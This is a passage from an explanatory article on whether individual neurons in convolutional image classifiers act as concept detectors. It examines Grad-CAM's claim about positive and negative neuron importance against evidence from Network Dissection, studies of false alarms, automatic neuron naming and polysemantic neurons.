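# Neurons as concept detectors in convolutional networks, and what positive and negative neuron importance means for a class score

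## Neurons, class scores and the claim about signed importance

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that processes an image through a series of layers, each of which applies small grids of learned numbers across the whole picture. When used as an image classifier, it takes in pixels and returns a score for each class, such as "bookstore" or "waterfall", on a fixed list. The computation in the layers in between is much harder to describe. One popular view is that single neurons in those layers respond to things a person can name, such as shelves, water or dog faces. If that is right, one could explain a classification by listing the neurons that mattered most to it and what each one responds to.

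*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) gives a rule for reading such a list. The method assigns each neuron a number, called its importance for a class, which can be positive or negative. Under the rule, a positive number means that the presence of the neuron's concept raises the class score, and a negative number means that its absence raises the score. The rule rests on several technical notions, and how far one should believe it depends on exactly what they mean.

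### Feature maps

To a computer, a colour image is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer turns one stack of grids into another using filters, also called kernels. A filter is a small block of weights that slides across the input. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath them and adds up the products. When the input has several grids, the filter has a separate slice for each one, and the layer adds the results from all slices at each position to get a single output grid. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) calls this grid a feature map.

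The textbook chapter *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* gives a small numerical example. The input is two 3×3 grids. The first holds the numbers 0 to 8, row by row, and the second holds 1 to 9. The filter has two 2×2 slices, one with weights 0, 1, 2, 3 and the other with weights 1, 2, 3, 4. At the top-left position, the first slice gives 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19, and the second gives 1×1 + 2×2 + 4×3 + 5×4 = 37. Their sum, 56, is the first entry of the feature map. The other three positions give 72, 104 and 120.

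Each filter produces one feature map, so a layer with 256 filters produces 256 maps. Here, "neuron", "unit" and "channel" all mean one filter, applied with the same weights at every position. Some authors reserve "neuron" for the filter at a single position. The feature map of neuron k is usually written A^k, and each number in it is an activation.

The layer may add a constant, the bias, to each sum. It then applies a function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, before passing the results to the next layer. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) write this function as relu(x) = max(x, 0) in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the bias in the textbook case were −60, the four sums would become −4, 12, 44 and 60, and ReLU would turn them into 0, 12, 44 and 60. An activation after ReLU is therefore never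 negative, and it doesn't show how far below zero the sum was, since −4 and −400 both become 0.

The network learns its weights in training rather than having them set by hand. Zeiler and Fergus trained their network on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes, and the training procedure adjusted all the filters so that the network's output agreed better with the labels. The procedure does not specify which neurons should respond to fur or to wheels. What a neuron in a middle layer responds to is a by-product of fitting the labels, and researchers have to find it out after training.

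Depth matters too, because a neuron in a late layer responds to a much larger part of the image than one in an early layer. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied networks with five convolutional layers, whose maps shrink from 55×55 positions in the first layer to 13×13 in the fifth. After pooling, one position in the first layer's maps can depend on a patch of the image 19 pixels wide, and one in the fifth layer's maps on a patch 195 pixels wide. Zhou and colleagues found that the part of the larger patch that actually affected the activation was about 70 pixels wide. A 19-pixel patch has room for an edge or a blotch of colour, while 70 pixels may be enough for a whole lamp. Studies of named neurons therefore mostly concern the last convolutional layer.

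### From maps to a score for each class

The last part of the network has to turn the stack of maps into one number per class. Older designs do this with several fully connected layers, in which a separate weight connects each input to each output. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, objected that such layers act as a black box between the maps and the classes, and that they tend to fit accidents of the training data. They proposed global average pooling instead, which reduces each feature map to the average of its values. For the 2×2 map above, that average is (0 + 12 + 44 + 60) / 4 = 29. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network had a test error of 10.41% with average pooling and 11.59% with a fully connected layer in its place.

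Lin and colleagues gave each class its own feature map, and the average of that map was the class's score. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, put a linear layer after the averages, an arrangement which GoogLeNet, a well-known network of the time, already had. Write F_k for the pooled activation of neuron k. The score of class c is then

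S_c = w_1^c × F_1 + w_2^c × F_2 + … 

with one term for every neuron in the last convolutional layer. The weight w_k^c belongs to one pair of neuron and class. It can be positive or negative, and it stays the same from image to image, while F_k changes. Their product is the neuron's contribution, that is, what the neuron adds to or takes from the class score on that particular image. The networks in this study had 1,024 neurons in the last convolutional layer and 1,000 classes, so each class score was a sum of 1,024 contributions. (Zhou and colleagues write F_k as the sum over positions rather than the average, which changes everything by the same constant factor. They also set the bias to zero, since it had little or no effect on accuracy.)

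This 2015 paper already uses some of the vocabulary of the later claim. It calls w_k^c the "importance" of neuron k for class c. It also describes the neuron's feature map as a map of where some visual pattern is present, which it presents as an expectation based on earlier work.

The class scores, also called logits, can be any real numbers. A final function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If two classes have scores 2 and 0, then e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, so the probabilities are about 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88 and 1 / 8.39 = 0.12. Because the total includes every class, the probability of one class depends on the scores of all the others. A procedure that maximises a class's probability can therefore succeed by lowering the other classes' scores, which is why Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in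 *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with scores instead of probabilities. The Grad-CAM rule also uses the class score before the softmax.

### What a gradient says

In a network that ends with pooling and a linear layer, the weight connecting a neuron to a class shows how the neuron affects that class's score. Many networks have no such weight. VGG-16, which Selvaraju and colleagues used for their explanations in words, has fully connected layers with ReLUs between the last feature maps and the scores, so a neuron affects a class score through thousands of intermediate values. One could replace those layers with average pooling and retrain the network, but Zhou and colleagues found that this usually lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points.

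One way around this problem is to use the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes when some quantity changes very slightly and everything else stays fixed. If the score is linear, the gradient is the weight. Otherwise, as Simonyan and colleagues explain, the gradient gives the linear function that best approximates the score near the given image. The gradient may therefore differ between images.

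The gradient describes only how the score responds to small changes in an activation. As a made-up example, suppose a class score depends on one activation a as max(2a − 3, 0). At a = 2 the score is 1 and the gradient is 2, which correctly predicts that raising a to 2.1 brings the score to 1.2. Extending the same straight line to a = 0 would predict a score of −3, but the true score is 0. At a = 1 the gradient is zero, even though raising a to 2 would lift the score from 0 to 1.

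Simonyan and colleagues computed gradients with respect to pixels and kept only their size, so their maps show which pixels the score is most sensitive to, but not whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. Grad-CAM instead takes the gradient with respect to the feature maps of a convolutional layer and keeps the sign. It averages this gradient over a neuron's map to get the neuron's importance, α. To a first approximation, slightly higher activations across the map would raise the class score on this image if α is positive and lower it if α is negative.

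### The claim and its parts

Grad-CAM is mainly a method for drawing heat maps. It uses the importances to combine the feature maps into one coarse picture of the image regions that count in favour of a class. In an earlier version of the paper, Selvaraju and colleagues list their contributions without any mention of explanations in words. Those come in with the journal version, whose section 7 contains the rule about signs. The whole statement takes up two sentences, and it is easier to examine as three premises:

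1. Neurons act as detectors of concepts.
2. If a neuron's importance for a class is positive, the presence of its concept leads to an increase in the class score.
3. If a neuron's importance for a class is negative, the absence of its concept leads to an increase in the class score.

In the original wording, the second and third premises refer to "higher positive values" and "higher negative values", where the latter presumably means values further below zero. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude from the premises that the names of neurons can serve as an explanation of a decision. They name the neurons of the last convolutional layer using a method from Bau and colleagues, sort them by importance for the class, and present the names of the five highest and the five lowest. For a photograph that the network labels a bookstore, "book" and "shelf" are among the highest, and "sky" and "car" are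 among the lowest.

They describe the first premise as one of the "hypotheses presented in the literature", not as their own finding or an established one. They also put the word "detectors" in quotation marks and call the whole argument an intuition. They credit the hypothesis to Zeiler and Fergus, who traced the strongest activations back to the pixels that caused them, and to Zhou and colleagues' study of scene networks, in which people named the common theme in the images that activated a neuron most. The textbook chapter with the numerical case above is more cautious about interpreting channels one at a time. It points out that training makes the channels useful jointly, so a combination of several channels may detect an edge.

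The second and third premises have no citation. Section 7 follows them with example images but reports no experiment that adds a concept to a picture or removes one and then measures the score. Both premises use the causal verb "leads to". Read literally, the second means that a picture with shelves gets a higher bookstore score than the same picture without them, and the third means that adding, say, water to a picture lowers that score.

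The gradient alone doesn't show that shelves raise the bookstore score or that the absence of water does, because it relates the score to a neuron's activation, not to a concept. The first premise has to supply the link between the concept and the activation. For a positive importance, the reasoning is that shelves in the picture raise the activation of the shelf neuron, and a higher activation raises the bookstore score, so shelves raise the score. For a negative importance, it is that the activation of the water neuron is lower without water, and a lower activation raises the bookstore score, so the absence of water raises the score. Both arguments also assume that the gradient describes the change in activation well. The gradient is only reliable for small changes, and adding a wall of shelves to a photograph is hardly a small change.

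The three premises are not enough to support the conclusion about explanations. They cover whether each neuron raises or lowers the score, but not how much of the score those ten neurons make up, so someone could accept all three and still doubt that ten names account for a decision.

### A toy classifier

All of this is easier to follow on a network small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a classifier has just three neurons in its last convolutional layer, with the names shelf, water and sky, and three classes: bookstore, library and waterfall. Each neuron's activation on an image is a single number, which one can think of as its feature map after average pooling. A linear layer without bias turns the three activations into the class scores, with these invented weights:

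| Class | Shelf | Water | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookstore | 2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Library | 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Waterfall | −1 | 3 | 0.5 |

The test image produces an activation of 1.5 in the shelf neuron, 0 in the water neuron and 0.2 in the sky neuron. Each score is the sum of weight times activation over the three neurons, in the order of the table:

- Bookstore: 2 × 1.5 + (−1) × 0 + (−0.5) × 0.2 = 3 + 0 − 0.1 = 2.9
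- Library: 1.5 × 1.5 + (−1) × 0 + (−1.5) × 0.2 = 2.25 + 0 − 0.3 = 1.95
- Waterfall: (−1) × 1.5 + 3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = −1.5 + 0 + 0.1 = −1.4

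## When a neuron counts as a detector of a concept

The toy classifier's neurons already had names, but in a trained network, a researcher has to decide whether "shelf" fairly describes what activates a neuron. The number of detectors the researcher finds depends heavily on what they count as a detector.

The literature uses at least four standards for concept detectors. The loosest, which could be called the top-image test, is based only on the images that activate a neuron most strongly. A neuron passes as a shelf detector, for example, if nearly all of its top 20 or 60 images show shelves. Precision and recall also take the other images into account, and both need a threshold above which the neuron counts as active. Precision is the share of images above the threshold that show the concept, and recall is the share of images showing the concept that are above the threshold. The fourth standard,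 intersection over union (IoU), measures overlap within the image. It is the area shared by the active region and the concept, divided by the area the two cover together.

A neuron can easily pass the top-image test and still have poor precision. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 photographs show shelves, and that 19 of the 20 photographs with a neuron's strongest responses show shelves and the other shows a window blind. The neuron passes with 95%. It is also active, though more weakly, on another 980 photographs, of which 141 show shelves and the rest show blinds, staircases, radiators and brick walls. In total it is active on 1,000 photographs, 160 of them with shelves, so its recall is 160/200 = 80% and its precision is 160/1,000 = 16%. "Horizontal stripes" might be a better name for it than "shelves". Raising the threshold so that the neuron counts as active on only the top 20 photographs lifts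 precision to 95% but lowers recall to 19/200 = 9.5%.

IoU can be computed by dividing one of the photographs into 100 squares. If the shelves cover 40 squares and the neuron is active on 20, with 15 in both regions, the two regions together cover 45 squares and the IoU is 15/45 = 0.33.

The top-image test is not enough to support the Grad-CAM rule. Someone who reads "shelf" in an explanation will assume that the network found shelves in the picture, and the reliability of that assumption depends on the neuron's precision. Inferring from the presence of shelves that the shelf neuron is more active requires something like recall, but the neuron must also be less active when there are no shelves. A neuron that is equally active on every picture has perfect recall, but adding shelves to a picture doesn't change its activation.

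### Evidence from the strongest responses

The two studies that Selvaraju and colleagues cite for their first premise both rely on the images that activate a neuron most strongly. Zeiler and Fergus took a random subset of the neurons in each layer and found each neuron's nine strongest activations on ImageNet's validation photographs. They showed the nine image patches next to reconstructions of what had caused each activation. To make each reconstruction, they set every other activation in the layer to zero and ran approximate inverses of the network's operations, layer by layer, back to the pixels.

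The patches fall into recognisable groups that change with depth. Neurons in the second layer respond to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and some in the third to mesh patterns or text. Some fourth-layer neurons respond to dog faces or birds' legs, and some in the fifth to keyboards or to dogs in many poses. The reconstructions sometimes correct a first impression of what a neuron detects. The nine patches for one fifth-layer neuron had little in common in the foreground, but the reconstructions suggested that it was responding to the grass behind the objects.

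Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square across three photographs and recorded the activity of the most active fifth-layer neuron for each. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, that neuron's activity fell when the square covered the dog's face. This is better evidence than a gallery of patches, because it changes the picture and measures the neuron, but it covers only three photographs. In the second photograph, the most active neuron responded to text on a car, while the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel, so high activity in a neuron doesn't show that the classifier relies most on what the neuron responds to. The paper has no figures for how many neurons have a clear theme, or for how often a dog-face neuron is active on something else.

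In their study of scene networks, Zhou and colleagues quantified the themes. They compared two networks of the same design. One had learned to recognise ImageNet's classes, and the other had learned to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bookstores, from 2.4 million photographs. The scene network's training data did not mark where the beds or books were. For each neuron, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw the 60 images that activated it most, cropped to the region responsible for the activation. They described the common theme in their own words, marked the images that didn't fit, and assigned the theme to one of six types, from simple colours to whole scenes. To catch careless workers, the researchers mixed in three images that did not belong.

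In each layer, around 60% of the neurons had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their images. In the scene network's last convolutional layer, 15 neurons had buildings as their theme, nine had people and six had lamps. By the authors' count, 115 of that layer's 256 neurons did not detect objects, and the other 141 did.

The network seems to have neurons for these objects because the objects help to tell scenes apart. The number of neurons for an object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the most informative one for recognising a scene, but only at 0.54 with how common it was in photographs. In another test, Zhou and colleagues removed objects from photographs one at a time, always taking the one whose loss lowered the correct class's score least, until the network got the scene wrong. In the bookstore photographs, the bookcase remained in 96% of cases and shelves in 67%.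 This gives some support to the idea that shelves matter to a bookstore score, though the test doesn't measure the role of any particular neuron.

Zhou and colleagues call their 75% measure precision, but it is the top-image test, since it leaves out every image below the top 60. It also doesn't measure recall. There is reason to expect low recall, because each of the six lamp neurons responds to a particular type of lamp and so will miss lamps of the other types.

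### Network Dissection

Labelling neurons by hand becomes expensive in networks with thousands of them. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) therefore automated the process by comparing each neuron's activations with images in which every region was already labelled. The neuron names in the Grad-CAM explanations come from this method.

The labelled images come from a collection called Broden, which combines five existing datasets. It covers 1,197 concepts, among them objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and 11 colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, though scene and texture labels cover the whole image. One pixel can have several labels: a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The method then treats each neuron as if its job were to colour in the region of a concept:

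1. Run all the Broden images through the network and collect the neuron's feature map for each one.
2. Find the activation level that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. This is its threshold.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labelled image, filling in the values between the original positions by interpolation.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. These pixels form the neuron's active region.
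5. For each concept, add up the overlap between the active region and the concept over all images, and divide it by the total area that the two cover together. The sums include only images with labels of the concept's type.
6. Call the neuron a detector if its best IoU is above 0.04, and give it the name of that concept.

The 0.5% threshold is strict, since in a layer with 13×13 maps it leaves less than one active position per image on average. The IoU cut-off of 0.04 is low. If precision P and recall R are computed over pixels instead of images, then 1/IoU = 1/P + 1/R − 1, so a neuron with equal precision and recall passes once both are above 1/13, or about 8%. A neuron can therefore count as a "shelf" detector even when more than nine tenths of its active region lies outside the shelves.

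The method itself partly explains these low scores. If a concept covers 10% of all pixels and a neuron's active region covers 0.5%, the IoU can't exceed about 0.05, even if the active region lies entirely inside the concept. This limit is approximate because the sums leave out some images. Scores can be much higher for small, distinctive objects, and the best detectors for buses and aeroplanes have an IoU above 0.25. Bau and colleagues say that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. This supports their comparisons between networks, but not the claim that a particular neuron detects a particular concept.

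They also checked the names against human judgement. Raters saw 15 highly activating image patches for a neuron and voted on whether a phrase, supplied by either a person or the algorithm, described most of them. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of the work, gives the fullest results. They are for AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5), trained on scenes. The table's third column covers neurons for which raters accepted a human-written description, whatever the neuron's IoU. The next three columns give the most common types among these neurons, and the last two show how often a second group of raters accepted the human phrases and the algorithm's names.

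| Layer | Neurons | Describable | Colour | Texture | Object | Human phrases accepted | Algorithm's names accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

Early layers mostly detect colours and textures, while late layers mostly detect objects. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the algorithm's names, not far below the 91% for human phrases. But they judged each name by 15 top patches, so this check also relies on top images. It also leaves out the 62 neurons in that layer without an accepted description.

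The number of detectors varies with the network and its training. In the journal version, ResNet had detectors for the most different concepts in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had detectors for more concepts than networks trained on ImageNet. Names also depend on the vocabulary, because a neuron that responds to something missing from Broden gets a poor score or the nearest available word. The algorithm chose "crosswalk" where people saw "horizontal lines", and "chequered" where they saw "windows". Both names in a pair may fit the same top images but lead to different predictions, such as what happens when someone adds a crosswalk to a picture.

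### Are single neurons special?

A layer with 256 neurons also contains countless mixtures of them, such as "neuron 12 plus half of neuron 80 minus neuron 200". An earlier study, which Bau and colleagues cite, had claimed that random mixtures are as interpretable as single neurons. If so, there would be no reason to explain a decision using single neurons rather than random mixtures.

Bau and colleagues tested this on an AlexNet trained on scenes. They replaced the 256 neurons in its last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of those neurons. They chose mixtures that amount to rotating the coordinate axes, which preserves all the information in the layer.

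In the toy classifier, we can replace the shelf and water neurons with two mixtures, (shelf + water)/√2 and (water − shelf)/√2, without changing any class score. The test image has a shelf activation of 1.5 and a water activation of 0, so the mixtures have values of 1.06 and −1.06. The bookstore weights of 2 and −1 become 0.71 and −2.12. The contribution to the bookstore score is then 0.71 × 1.06 + (−2.12) × (−1.06) = 0.75 + 2.25 = 3, the same as before. But the first mixture responds to both shelves and water, so no single word describes it.

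After the full rotation, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times each on a scene network and an ImageNet network, and the number fell in both. They also retrained the fully connected layers of a scene network on top of the original or the rotated layer. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original layer and 51.7% with the rotated one, so the later layers can work almost equally well with either.

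This is good evidence that training tends to align concepts with single neurons to some degree, and the best support in these studies for the first premise of the Grad-CAM rule. It doesn't show that single neurons represent concepts best, because the comparison was only with random mixtures. A mixture chosen to represent shelves might do so better than any one neuron. The alignment also doesn't seem necessary for accuracy. When Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, accuracy was 50.5% instead of 50.0%, but there were significantly fewer detectors.

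The rotation experiment also shows that top images can mislead. The top patches of one random mixture looked like a consistent set of heads, but its IoU for heads over the whole dataset was low. Anyone who saw only the patches would have called it a head detector. This may be why random mixtures originally looked as meaningful as neurons.

### False alarms

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) looked at more than the images that activate each unit most strongly. They ran AlexNet on ImageNet's training photographs, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded how strongly each one activated about 5,200 units in the last three hidden layers.

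At a high threshold, one unit in a fully connected layer detects Monarch butterflies with high precision but misses most of them. Of its 60 strongest responses, 59 are to Monarchs, but the photographs include 1,241 Monarchs, so a threshold that lets only those 60 images through has a recall of about 5%. Monarchs appear at every level of activation, and 72 do not activate the unit at all.

A lower threshold catches more butterflies at the price of more false alarms. Gale and colleagues looked for the best compromise using a measure called informedness, which is recall plus specificity minus 1. Specificity is the share of the other images that stay below the threshold. The unit's best informedness was 0.82 out of a possible 1, which sounds respectable. Yet they report that more than 99% of the images above that threshold were not Monarchs. (Their other figures imply slightly less than 99%.)

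Both numbers can be true because Monarchs are rare, at about one photograph in 580. If 94% of Monarchs and 12% of other photographs exceed the threshold, there are about 1,170 hits and 86,000 false alarms. In a collection where half the photographs were Monarchs, the same unit would have a precision of 89%. One could therefore object that Gale and colleagues' result is as much about rare classes as about neurons. The objection has some force if the question is whether butterflies tend to raise the unit's activation, because on average they evidently do. It has much less force against using an active unit to infer that a picture contains a butterfly, because most named things are absent from most pictures and anyone making such an inference faces the same imbalance.

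Another objection is that Gale and colleagues mostly tested units against ImageNet's classes, and a concept needn't coincide with a class. A neuron that detected dog faces perfectly would respond to many breeds and so score badly for each one. In the last convolutional layer, no neuron had more than 77% of its 100 strongest responses come from a single class, but a low share might just mean that the neuron's concept is broader than a class or is only part of an object.

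To test bus detectors, they took 49 neurons that Network Dissection had labeled "bus" in three networks and measured their activations on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, including 300 of school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses. In VGG-16 trained on scenes, the two neurons with the highest IoU were active to some degree on 99% of the buses, but also on 64% and 49% of the other photographs. Their average activation was eight to ten times higher for buses. Even so, only 45 and 53 of the 100 images that activated them most strongly were buses, and none of the 49 neurons had more than 58 buses in its top 100. In GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the neuron with the highest IoU for "bus" had none.

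The neurons may respond to some feature that buses often have, such as rows of windows, and "bus" may have been the closest word in Broden. Missing labels are a less plausible explanation. ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, so a few of the apparent errors may be street scenes with a bus in them, but that could hardly explain a top 100 with no labelled buses.

Gale and colleagues accept that how selective a neuron must be to count as a detector is a question of terminology. They suggest one reasonable standard, which is that the neuron has a threshold at which its hits outnumber both its misses and its false alarms. They conclude that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers by that standard. This is compatible with the rotation result, because neurons can match concepts much better than random mixtures of neurons do and still be poor detectors.

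Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) later found the same combination of good recall and many false alarms. In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, they named the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of a scene classifier, which is fully connected rather than convolutional. Their method chose the names from about two million categories derived from Wikipedia. For each name, they collected Google Images results and counted how many activated the neuron, then did the same with images of other things.

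The neuron for "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a motorway, was active on 95.5% of the images of central reservations and on 85.0% of the others. An active neuron therefore raises the odds of a central reservation by a factor of only 95.5/85.0 = 1.12. A "skyscraper" neuron distinguished its concept better, with 99.4% against 54.9%. Counting only strong activations reduces false alarms. The central-reservation neuron exceeded 60% of its highest recorded value on just 2.9% of the other images. But a high threshold may miss most instances of the concept, as the butterfly unit shows.

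Dalal and colleagues define a neuron's error margin as the share of images without its concept that still activate it, and suggest reporting it to users as the chance that a detection is wrong. For the "buffet" neuron, with a threshold of 20% of its highest activation, the margin is 12.4%. This is the chance that the neuron is active when there is no buffet, but a user needs the chance that there is no buffet when the neuron is active. If one picture in a hundred shows a buffet, that chance is at least about 94%, because the neuron activates on at most 83.6% of pictures with a buffet and on 12.4% of the far more numerous pictures without one.

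### Automatic names

Later methods don't need a fixed list of words. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) presents MILAN, which generates an open-ended description of each neuron from the 15 images that activate that neuron most, with the active regions marked. The researchers trained MILAN on human descriptions of about 20,000 neurons from seven networks, with three people describing each neuron.

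A model trained on these descriptions tends to produce generic phrases. For example, "text" is true of a neuron that responds to text on screens, but also of many other neurons. MILAN therefore searches for the description d that maximises log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), where E is the neuron's images and λ is 0.2. The second term lowers the score of phrases that people would use for almost any neuron. MILAN described one neuron as "grass around animals", and that neuron was indeed inactive on grass without animals nearby.

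On networks left out of its training, MILAN's descriptions were closer to human ones than Network Dissection's names were. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on four networks on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection. It sometimes made odd errors, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, and for one that responded to both dog faces and cupcakes, MILAN mentioned only the dog faces. The human descriptions were based on the same 15 images as MILAN's, so if those images are misleading, both descriptions will be wrong in the same way.

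A newer approach tests a proposed name on pictures that weren't used to choose it. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to make pictures from the name, then counts how many activate the neuron above the level that only 1% of ordinary test photographs reach. For one neuron in ResNet-18, the candidates were "curly dense coat" and "small round beards", both drawn from the images that activated it most. The neuron passed that level for 98% of the pictures generated from the first name and 26% of those from the second, so the method kept only the first.

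Ji and colleagues used this activation rate to compare naming methods on the layer before the output in a ResNet-50. The average was 45% for Network Dissection, 46% for MILAN, and 55% to 58% for CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on pictures and captions to match a neuron's images to a list of words. Arbitrary photographs would be expected to reach only 1%, so the names are informative. But with the two older methods, on average, more than half of the pictures made to fit a neuron's name fail to activate it strongly.

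The paper's own method, SIEVE, reached 86%, but the comparison favors it. SIEVE first drops neurons whose strongest responses don't stand out clearly from their typical ones. It then discards names that score below its initial average and recalculates the average over the rest. Without this verification step, the figure was 73%. The gain comes partly from leaving some neurons unnamed, which is probably sensible, since a doubtful name would make an explanation worse. The scores also depend on how closely the generated pictures resemble those the network was trained on. On a network trained on satellite images, which the generated pictures did not resemble well, SIEVE's average fell to 75% and CLIP-Dissect's to 43%.

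The activation rate is a kind of recall, measured on artificial pictures. A neuron that detects horizontal stripes but is labeled "shelf" could score close to 100%, because pictures of shelves have stripes. Catching the mistake would also require testing the neuron on pictures of blinds and radiators.

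## Neurons with several concepts, and concepts spread over several neurons

Most naming methods give a neuron a single name, which makes sense if each neuron detects one concept and each concept has its own neuron. But a neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, like the one for dog faces and cupcakes that MILAN described only as a dog-face neuron. The network may also spread a concept over many neurons, none of which detects it well alone. In either case, we can't infer that a concept raises or lowers a class score just because a neuron does.

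### Several concepts in one neuron

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) considered whether these might share some subtle feature. They used feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of an image to maximise a neuron's activation. The resulting images contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the neuron seems to respond to each separately. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic.

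A neuron can respond to varied pictures without being polysemantic. The same network has a neuron for dog heads that is active whether the head faces left or right, and both views belong to one concept. What counts as one concept is partly a matter of judgement. A neuron for cat faces and cat legs could be called a cat neuron, but no ordinary word covers both cats and the fronts of cars.

Olah and colleagues think polysemantic neurons result from superposition, in which a network spreads a concept over neurons that mainly do something else. In InceptionV1, they found that one layer has a neuron just for cars, but the next layer spreads the car concept over several neurons, many of which are dog detectors. Spreading a concept this way may save neurons for more important tasks.

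A made-up example with two neurons and three concepts shows how such a scheme can work:

| Picture | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Bird | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 1 |

If neuron A responds to dogs and cars, neuron B responds to birds and cars, and no neuron responds only to cars, the next layer can still recover all three concepts. A neuron that computes relu(A − B) is active only for the dog, relu(B − A) only for the bird, and relu(A + B − 1) only for the car. This fails when a dog and a bird appear together, because both neurons are then at 1, as they are for a car. The scheme therefore suits concepts that rarely appear in the same picture, the condition Olah and colleagues give for dogs and cars.

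A concept can be represented by a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. A layer of n neurons has only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions at almost right angles grows exponentially with n. A layer could therefore represent many more concepts than it has neurons, with only slight interference between them.

In this account, the same arrangement produces both polysemantic neurons and concepts spread over several neurons. The evidence for this account in *Zoom In* comes from close study of a few neurons and their connections. Olah and colleagues call their main claims speculative and don't estimate how many neurons are polysemantic.

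### Names with AND, OR and NOT

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, give such an estimate for one layer. Their method keeps the thresholds and the IoU of Network Dissection, but it can label a neuron with a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The search starts with the single concepts that have the highest IoU. It combines each of them with further concepts using AND, OR and NOT, keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU, and repeats this for formulas of up to ten concepts. This beam search can miss the best formula because it discards most candidates along the way. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) aims to fix this.

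Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. For one neuron, the best single name was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of three concepts raised this to 0.12, and one of ten concepts to 0.17. The ten-concept formula included pitches, baseball fields, and tennis and volleyball courts, but excluded football fields. The neuron apparently responds to sports grounds in general.

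Over the whole layer, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single names to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some increase was to be expected because the formulas include single names as a special case. Even 0.099 is low, since a neuron with equal precision and recall would have only about 18% of each, compared with about 11% at 0.059. Mu and Andreas suggest that the behaviour that the formulas don't explain may come from noise, mistakes by the neurons, or concepts missing from the labels.

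The formulas also distinguish neurons that share a name. When each name was a single concept, 15 neurons were named "pool table" and 12 "house", and only 42% of the names belonged to just one neuron. When the names were formulas of up to three concepts, 97% of them belonged to just one neuron. Two neurons with the same name in a Grad-CAM explanation may therefore respond to rather different things.

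To see whether the formulas made sense, Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of the neurons by hand. They judged that 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 40 (31%) were polysemantic, with at least some unrelated concepts. Of the 88, 50 had formulas with obviously related words, such as words about bathrooms. Another 28 had a clear visual theme, though the words in their formulas looked unrelated. For example, the neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" seems to detect vertical rails, for which the dataset has no label. The other 10 detected a narrower version of a labelled concept, such as water that isn't blue.

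These percentages depend on the researchers' judgement of which concepts belong together, and on each neuron's highest 0.5% of activations. They are still useful as a rough guide. About a third of this sample was polysemantic, and many of the other neurons took more than one word to describe. A NOT in a formula means that the neuron's active region doesn't overlap with the concept in the dataset. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't prove the concept suppresses the neuron.

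A more exact name for a neuron can give us reason to expect behavior that a broad name like "water" would not. One of the neurons that contributed most to the class "swimming hole" responded to water that wasn't blue. When Mu and Andreas turned the water in a picture blue, many of the networks they tried changed their prediction from "swimming hole" to "grotto".

### Random directions

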